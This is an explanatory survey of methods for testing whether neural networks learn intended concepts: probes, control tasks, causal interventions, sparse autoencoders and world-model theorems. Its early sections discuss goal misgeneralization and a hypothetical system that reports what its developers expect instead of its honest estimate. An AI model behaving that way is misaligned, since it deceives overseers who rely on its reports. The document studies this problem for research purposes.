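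*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare counterexamples may fail to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Suppose the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner then has an average reward at most 0.001 below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent within 0.001 of the best average, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the learner's inductive bias determines whether it does.

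Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible agent, a shortfall called regret. An agent that responds correctly to every maze has zero regret, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and an agent within 0.001 of that minimum loses at most 0.001 in any maze, however rare. The guarantee holds only if the trainer can produce the mazes that separate the goals and reward the agent correctly in them. In experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases.

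An intervention changes one factor and keeps the others the same. The cow company could photograph a field with a cow in it, then photograph the same field after the cow has left. The grass is the same in both pictures, so it can't account for the different labels.

Labels from several settings can also help separate the two concepts, without anyone having to stage pictures. If grass predicts the label 95% of the time on one farm and 70% on another, while the animal's shape predicts it equally well on both, the company can train the network to prefer the rule that holds on both farms. It has to record which farm each photograph came from, because pooling the photographs hides the difference. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test of vision-language models, notes that shortcuts are hard to remove when the labels give only the answer and not the reasons for it.

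Without such information, the model's inductive bias determines which concept it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. The studies used different objects, so it is not safe to assume that other agents share either preference.

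Training history also mattered. Most of Brown and Young's agents learned two goals in sequence, and a preference from the first stage often lasted through the second. If both goals were red, the agent valued red more and learned less about the second object's shape. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but large language models also go through several stages of training.

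Some concepts cannot be told apart because nobody can label the examples on which they differ. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Its developers want its best estimate of whether the sun shone, but they have only the same measurements to judge by. If their judgements are right throughout training, a system that reports its own estimate earns the same reward as one that predicts what the developers will conclude. If an instrument later fails in a way that both systems recognise but the developers do not, the systems will give different answers, and the developers will approve of the wrong one.

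Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still produce an honest system if the learner's inductive bias favours one. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the system's internal states.

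## Tests of what a trained model has encoded

The app's answers alone can't show whether the company's network has a usable signal for "cow", so the company has to look at the activations. Researchers do this either by trying to read the concept from the activations or by changing the activations and watching the output.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in 2016. To test whether a trained network encodes the concept "cow", a researcher runs labelled photographs through it and records the activations h(x) of one layer. The researcher then keeps the network's weights fixed and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h(x) + b is positive for photographs of cows and negative for the others. Finally, they measure how often the probe is right on photographs not used in the fitting.

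A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the label on photographs like these. It doesn't show that the network's later layers use that sum, and in the waterbird networks they mostly didn't. The photographs also have to include cows on beaches and fields without cows, or the probe may learn to detect green instead of cows. The score also needs to be compared with the same probe's score on raw pixels or on an untrained network. If the probe does nearly as well on either, training has added little.

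### Control tasks with random labels

A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough layers and labelled examples it can learn the concept itself rather than detect it in the network's activations, even when the network is untrained. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this risk.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A probe, which is a small classifier, received ELMo's activations for each word in a sentence and had to choose one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising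 its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well when the labels were random, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

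That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks, because the score on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore doesn't settle whether the concept is present.

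For the cow app, the company could give each animal a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same animals. Giving each photograph its own random label wouldn't work, because the training labels wouldn't help the probe predict the held-out ones.

### Changing the activations

To test whether the network uses the information the probe reads, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and run the remaining layers. Suppose w has length 1 and a photograph of an empty beach gives w·h + b = −2. Adding 5w to the activations raises the reading to 3, which indicates a cow. The arithmetic guarantees this change in the reading, so researchers check whether the app's own answer also changes to "cow". Merullo and colleagues' causality score for factual relations came from a test of this kind.

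Pushing a model's activations in any direction might change its answer, so the change has to be compared with the effect of random directions of the same length. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports controls with random labels and random directions, and compares its results with the spread of results from each control.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move traps one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written list of moves gives only the tiles played, so a reader has to work out the colours.

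In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then removed every game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't have been relying on memorized games.

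Li and colleagues next fitted probes to read whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of tiles. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on as few as 1.7%, but the same kind of probe was wrong on about 25% of tiles on an untrained network. The probe therefore couldn't work out the board by itself, which is the worry about powerful probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board, but not linearly.

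Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
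| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The two probes perform differently because a disc's colour depends on an exclusive-or. A disc is white when either it belongs to the opponent or White is about to move, but not both. A linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is about what one would expect if it found the empty tiles and guessed the colours of the discs. About 53% of tiles are empty, and guessing half of the other 47% correctly brings the total to 76.5%.

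Both groups then changed the encoded board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their probe classified one tile as a different colour. They had to do this in several successive layers, because later layers also use information from before the change. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer. If the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board. With unedited activations, its predictions averaged 2.72 errors when checked against the altered board. The gradient method reduced this to 0.12, and adding the direction reduced it to 0.10. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

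The network had learned to track whose disc was whose without being told to, while people had found it natural to describe the discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Their example is a network that stores the square of the distance between two objects because gravity depends on it. A linear probe for distance does poorly on such a network, but one for squared distance succeeds. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only about the concept as the researcher described it. Before concluding that a network lacks a concept, it is worth trying other descriptions and a slightly more powerful probe with a baseline.

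The causal test leaves open whether the network can also predict legal moves without using its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few tiles are empty. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network may use both the board and simpler cues.

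*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. It recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled boards and found that the models had learned similar features.

### When AlphaZero learned human chess concepts

Probing a network repeatedly during training shows when a concept becomes readable. AlphaZero learned chess from self-play, without any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested it for concepts that people had already defined. Some, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Another 116 were more specific, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

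"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" fitted sparse linear probes, which use only a few activations, to each of 20 layers at many points in a training run of 1,000,000 steps. It used the same positions from human games every time, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from changes in AlphaZero. As controls, it fitted probes to the raw board input and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

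Many concepts became more readable from around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed quickly in this period. Stockfish's overall score for a position was barely readable at first, improved markedly after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for over 75% of the variation in that score. The timing was much the same in a second training run.

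The results varied with depth as well as time. In the trained network, threats and the balance of material were easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones. The later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in another form. Probing only the last layer would have missed it.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe was far more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows the exchange to the end, but AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of the exchange.

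These probes show a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a concept from something that goes along with it. A causal test is difficult in chess because changing whether a queen can be captured often also changes whether the king is in check, and editing the activations directly may create a state that no real position would produce.

Another way to test whether a model uses a concept is to set up situations where the concept matters. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did this for AlphaZero in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. By the end of training, AlphaZero encoded the useful concepts and used them to win games. But in 25% of the relevant tests, it still played moves that provably couldn't affect the result.

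### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts without human labels and had four leading grandmasters study the results. For language models, the main tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder. It turns the activations x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

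z = ReLU(Ax + a), x̂ = Bz + b.

Training adjusts A, a, B and b to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|, where the second term pushes the entries of z towards zero. Each column of B is a candidate feature, which researchers name by looking at the passages that activate it most. They hope these columns match the directions in which the network stores its features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far rarer than others. Each of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The features they missed were mostly the rare ones. When all features were equally common,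 TopK recovered 99.9%, but the other three found almost none.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the same researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. In one of the partly random versions, each column of B had to stay close to a random starting direction. The partly random versions did nearly as well as the ordinary ones on the usual tests.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
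|---|---|---|
| A description predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A feature identifies a known concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Close" allows a cosine similarity as low as 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, so these columns could still learn quite a lot. When the columns were fixed at random values, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but the score for identifying known concepts was 0.70, the same as with full training. With tens of thousands of candidates, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

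A more practical test is whether sparse autoencoders help with a task that people already do in other ways. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used them to build probes for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They used validation data to choose the best of several standard probing methods, then repeated the choice with the autoencoder probes added to the set. Adding these probes brought no consistent gain, even when there were few labelled examples or one answer was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison, plain logistic regression did better on average than the autoencoder probes when some training labels were wrong. It also tended to do better on eight data sets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

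Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to theory, because it is unclear how an autoencoder's features should relate to human concepts. They report better results from concept component analysis, which depends on the conditions of their theorem.

### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary probes also become less accurate when the inputs change. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a good probe scored 0.63 on the kind of data it had trained on and between 0.26 and 0.46 on other data. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. Only a hybrid method that included this probability beat that baseline on unfamiliar data, scoring 0.59.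 For long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to at most 0.12, though the baseline was no better than chance. The drop was smaller when a language model judged the answers, so it depended partly on the scoring method.

New probes fitted to each kind of data still worked well. The information was therefore present each time, but its relation to the activations had changed. Adequate representation requires a single readout, so success with one probe on pastures and another on beaches wouldn't establish it.

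A probe can also learn a shortcut of its own. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for whether a statement is true could fail on simple negations, which suggests the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as a reason to evaluate probes on unfamiliar data first. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts, apparently because they had relied on language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes had difficulty with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

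Some probes do transfer. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which language models mix up which obligation in a prompt belongs to whom. In all six models tested, a probe fitted once still outperformed the model's own confidence when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material. When the probe and the model's answer disagreed, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models in that experiment. The transfer tests changed one thing at a time, so they were probably milder than a move to a different task.

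The table gives the typical errors of each method.

| Method | What it detects | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A concept that a weighted sum can recover | The probe reads grass, which goes along with cows in its data | The network stores the concept in another form, as with black and white in Othello |
| Non-linear probe | A concept stored in a more complicated form | The probe learns the concept itself | Too few labels to fit the probe |
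| Control task | A probe that can succeed by memorising | A selective probe still reads a correlate | The activations make memorising easy, so a sound probe looks unselective |
| Causal intervention | A direction that affects the output | A large push disrupts the network and changes the answer for another reason | Other layers still carry the unchanged information |
| Probing during training | When a concept becomes readable | A correlate becomes readable first | The concept is present earlier, in a layer or form that the probe misses |
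| Sparse autoencoder | Candidate features that nobody named in advance | One of many thousands of features matches a concept by chance | Rare features |

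## Whether competent behaviour shows that the concept was learned

Competent behaviour is enough to establish what a system has learned in some cases but not in others, so probes and interventions still matter. A 2025 theorem shows that behaviour is enough, within limits, for agents that can achieve many different goals over many steps. But in the same year, researchers trained a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly, and its output was nonsense when they retrained it to predict the forces behind those orbits.

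The idea behind the theorem dates to 1970, when Conant and Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the 1970 proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state also meets that description. Their own theorem concerns how well an agent can predict its environment.

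### What an agent's choices reveal

The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some probability. Here, a world model is an estimate of this probability for every combination of s, a and s′, with a known limit on the error. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

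The agent also receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals ("reach the barn, then return to the charger") or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent, so if that agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose a farm robot can push a gate, which opens with probability P and then swings shut. To find P, an observer gives the robot goals that it can try to meet in one of two ways. If it turns left first, it succeeds if the gate opens at most r times in ten pushes, and if it turns right first, it succeeds if the gate opens more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the gate opens, so its first turn is in effect a bet on that number.

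If P is 0.7, "at most 6" comes true 35% of the time, so a good robot turns right. "At most 7" comes true 62% of the time, so it turns left. An observer who sees the robot switch at r = 7 can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74, because only those values make that switch the best choice. The observer needs only the robot's first turn for each r, so the robot doesn't have to push the gate.

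A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because choosing a 35% chance over a 65% chance would leave it far below 90% of the best possible result. It can choose the worse bet only when the two are nearly even, with chances between about 47% and 53%.

Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the gate and pushing it and one for the result. With one more for the first turn, an agent that handles goals of depth 51 can face bets about 25 pushes. For any depth n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

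√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 201 | 0.1 | 0.0033 |
| 0.001 | 2,221 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Quadrupling the goal depth halves the error. If an agent keeps achieving even a tenth of what is possible on long enough goals, its policy must contain accurate probabilities.

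Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate in the formula.

According to the theorem, the information is in the agent's policy as a whole, meaning its choices across many goals. A lookup table with the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem too, although no single entry represents a probability. Richens and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show that an agent uses a world model, for example to plan.

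### Rare events and immediate goals

In the table's fourth row, the permitted error is more than three times the probability. Suppose one push in a thousand makes the gate hit a calf. At depth 201, a bet can cover 100 pushes, and there is a 90% chance that the gate hits no calf in any of them. The best bet is therefore "none", and it would also be "none" if the true probability were zero or half a per cent. The robot may have learned the right figure, but it can succeed on these goals without it. Reducing the permitted error to the size of P takes a depth of about 2,200, and reducing it to a tenth of P takes about 222,000.

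If the agent has only immediate goals, its behaviour guarantees nothing about the probabilities. An agent that has to open a door with its next action needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not how likely. It presses the same button whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 0.2% and 0.1%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can derive a useful limit on a transition probability from an agent of this kind, even a perfect one.

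### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent that tosses a coin between two opposite bets succeeds half the time whatever P is. This is at least half of the best possible result, so its failure rate is at most 0.5, although its choices reveal nothing about P. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that randomised agents with a failure rate below 0.5 must learn the probabilities. The bound on the error again shrinks with the square root of the depth, but it is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 201, it is about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

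Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the agent now needs to handle only those that offer two alternatives. Their number grows exponentially, which still leaves far too many to test one by one.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

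Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network trained only to predict positions would also learn this force.

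They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet had not moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on a new task, to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different laws, including

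F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

None of the laws resembled Newton's. As a check, the researchers gave the true distances and masses to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

The check is unfair to the transformer in one respect, because only the simple method was given each planet's mass. The transformer had to infer the mass from two known forces in each test system, since a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit and their positions don't reveal it. But mass can't explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1.

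Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems, with ten known values of the force in each. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor too. The prompt didn't identify the values as forces, and the test was too small to conclude much about language models.

### The inductive bias probe

Forces are only one quantity a network could compute from the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures whether a network favours functions of the true state when it learns from a few examples.

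In their simplest experiment, a walker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. A network sees lists of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict the next one. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled lists, and recorded its answers for other lists. They did this with 100 different sets of labels and calculated two scores:

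- Respecting state (R-IB) measures how often the network gives the same answer to two lists that end in the same state.
- Distinguishing state (D-IB) measures how often it gives different answers to two lists that end in different states.

A network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes states, so both scores are needed. The researchers scaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They did the same for Othello, where the state is the whole board. The table gives the scores of five kinds of network after training on next-move prediction. The last row is for a transformer that was fine-tuned without that training.

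| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All five pretrained networks predicted a legal move every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet the scores are well below 1, and on the line they fell as the researchers added positions. The transformer did worst on the line, possibly because it can reread the whole list of moves at every step, while the other four networks carry a fixed-size memory from one move to the next and so have to keep track of the position.

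For orbits, the labels were linear functions of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The network's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

A transformer can encode the Othello board well and still score low on the inductive bias probe. This probe gives each whole board its own random label, so two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite labels. A network that encodes each tile separately will tend to give such boards the same answer, which lowers its score for distinguishing states. The low Othello scores are therefore compatible with the probing studies, in which a linear probe read the board almost perfectly from a similar transformer.

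Other results in the same paper support this reading. Pretraining lowered the transformer's Othello score for distinguishing states from 0.84 to 0.62, but it helped the network learn new facts about the board. When trained to identify which colour had more discs, the network was right 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without. When trained to identify which half of the board held more black discs, it was right 96.5% of the time with pretraining and 85.5% without.

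Vafa and colleagues explain the low scores by noting that different boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network trained to predict moves may treat such boards as one. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

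### Built-in assumptions that lead to Newton

The orbit network's training data did not favour Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses, since both predict the same positions. Which one the network learned therefore depended on its inductive bias, which engineers can change. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that three general assumptions are enough for a transformer to learn Newtonian forces.

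They first looked at how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. A linear readout from the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and the recovered positions for a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't locate a planet accurately can't calculate its distance from the sun, let alone the force. In small experiments on waves, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

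To address this, Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up when the transformer predicted many steps ahead, so the researchers added noise to the positions it saw in training, which made it more robust to such errors. With these two changes, the transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

The last change was to shorten the network's memory. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to work out both. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues report that the network came to represent forces instead when they gave it only the immediate past.

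This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues' result was not a general limit on transformers. But the new task was also easier, because each system had one planet and every sun had the same mass, while the original systems had up to ten planets and suns of different masses. If the suns differ, two positions no longer determine the next one, because the network also has to infer the sun's mass. Researchers also have to choose the length of the memory, which is much easier if they know Newton's mechanics. In a field without known laws, they might not know which assumption to build in.

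Engineers explicitly train other networks to model the world by predicting how a compressed description of the environment will change. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that networks trained with current objectives also fail to learn the environment's dynamics accurately.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also give identical answers to every possible input and still differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with small networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds its output.

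One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures drawn by neural networks. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, and the site varied the networks' weights and occasionally added units. The users had no set target and eventually arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave random weights to a network with the same layout and trained it by gradient descent to draw that skull, and its picture looks the same as the original.

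In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two sides don't match until the output layer. Changing one weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while the image remains recognisable as a skull. Similar changes in the trained network distort the whole picture.

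The researchers call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. An earlier experiment supports the idea that the objective matters. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley evolved networks to match particular Picbreeder images, without people selecting images along the way, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the original ones.

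Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with two other pictures and with ordinary ReLU units. They also looked for order in directions that run across many units, since examining units one at a time could miss it, and the trained network still looked disorganised. But they trained each network on only one picture, and training on a single skull puts little pressure on gradient descent to find a general rule of symmetry. The users had probably favoured symmetric pictures from the start. The researchers suggest training one network on many skulls, which might produce a unified representation or only more fragments.

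Their evidence about large models is much weaker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Such inconsistencies could come from two separate mechanisms or from a single mechanism that works less well on unfamiliar material. GPT-4's improvement doesn't show which explanation is right either because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, better training data could hide separate mechanisms without joining them.

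Studies of models' internals are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work on Othello networks that found many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and the tiles B4 and C4 are occupied. They also cite research on language models that add numbers using a collection of rules of thumb. These findings fit the hypothesis but don't show how common such narrow rules are in large models, or whether another kind of training would avoid them. Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured representations, but leaves experiments to future work.

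### What each side counts as a world model

Richens and colleagues count a network as a world model if it accurately predicts the next state from the current one. Vafa and colleagues' transformer comes close to meeting that definition for orbits like those in its training data, whether or not it has learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues instead require that the true state guide what the network learns next. Kumar and colleagues say the network should also handle each concept with a single mechanism that it reuses wherever the concept applies. A network can meet the first standard and fail the other two, so the experiments don't contradict the theorem.

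The systems also had very different tasks. The theorem's agent must succeed at goals for which the best choice depends on the transition probabilities, so a wrong estimate eventually causes it to fail. The orbit network had only one task, which it could do using ellipses. An agent that had to steer a spacecraft could not rely on ellipses, because the path stops being one when the engine fires. It would have to learn how thrust and gravity together change the motion, though it might still do so with a patchwork of rules.

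An agent can master every goal in one environment without being prepared for a different one. Suppose rain and mud always appear together on the farm. The robot can plan perfectly without having learned which causes the other, but only until somebody waters a field on a dry day and makes mud without rain. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which adapts to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged environment.

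The skull networks raise a different problem for the definition of adequate representation. Both meet the definition because they give the right colour for every possible input, but their internal differences matter when someone edits them or trains them further. A company that never changes its cow app could ignore such differences, but one that retrains the app each year to recognise new breeds might find that the update makes it worse at recognising old ones.

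The cow app is closest to the agent with immediate goals, since it gives one answer about one photograph and never has to act on the consequences. The original theorem also assumes that the agent receives the true state of the world, which for the app would include whether there is a cow in the field. The company therefore can't use this theorem to conclude from high accuracy on pasture photographs that the network has learned "cow".

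## The argument from adequate representation to trust

Suppose the company examines its network's activations and finds that they separate photographs with cows from photographs without them. It would now like to tell farmers that they can trust the app. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A system's behaviour depends on how it represents the situation.
2. Its representation draws the distinctions that the task concept draws.
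3. It still draws them in the conditions where people will use the system.
4. That representation, and not a proxy for it, governs the system's choices.

If all four premises hold, people can trust the system's behaviour on the task. Adequate representation means that r(h(x)) = c(x) for every input x in D, and it covers premises 2 and 3. Under premise 4, the app's answer is r(h(x)), so it equals c(x). In practice, the premises hold only for most inputs. If r(h(x)) is wrong on 2% of photographs and the app's answer differs from r(h(x)) on 3%, the app is wrong on at most 5%, because every wrong answer involves at least one of these faults.

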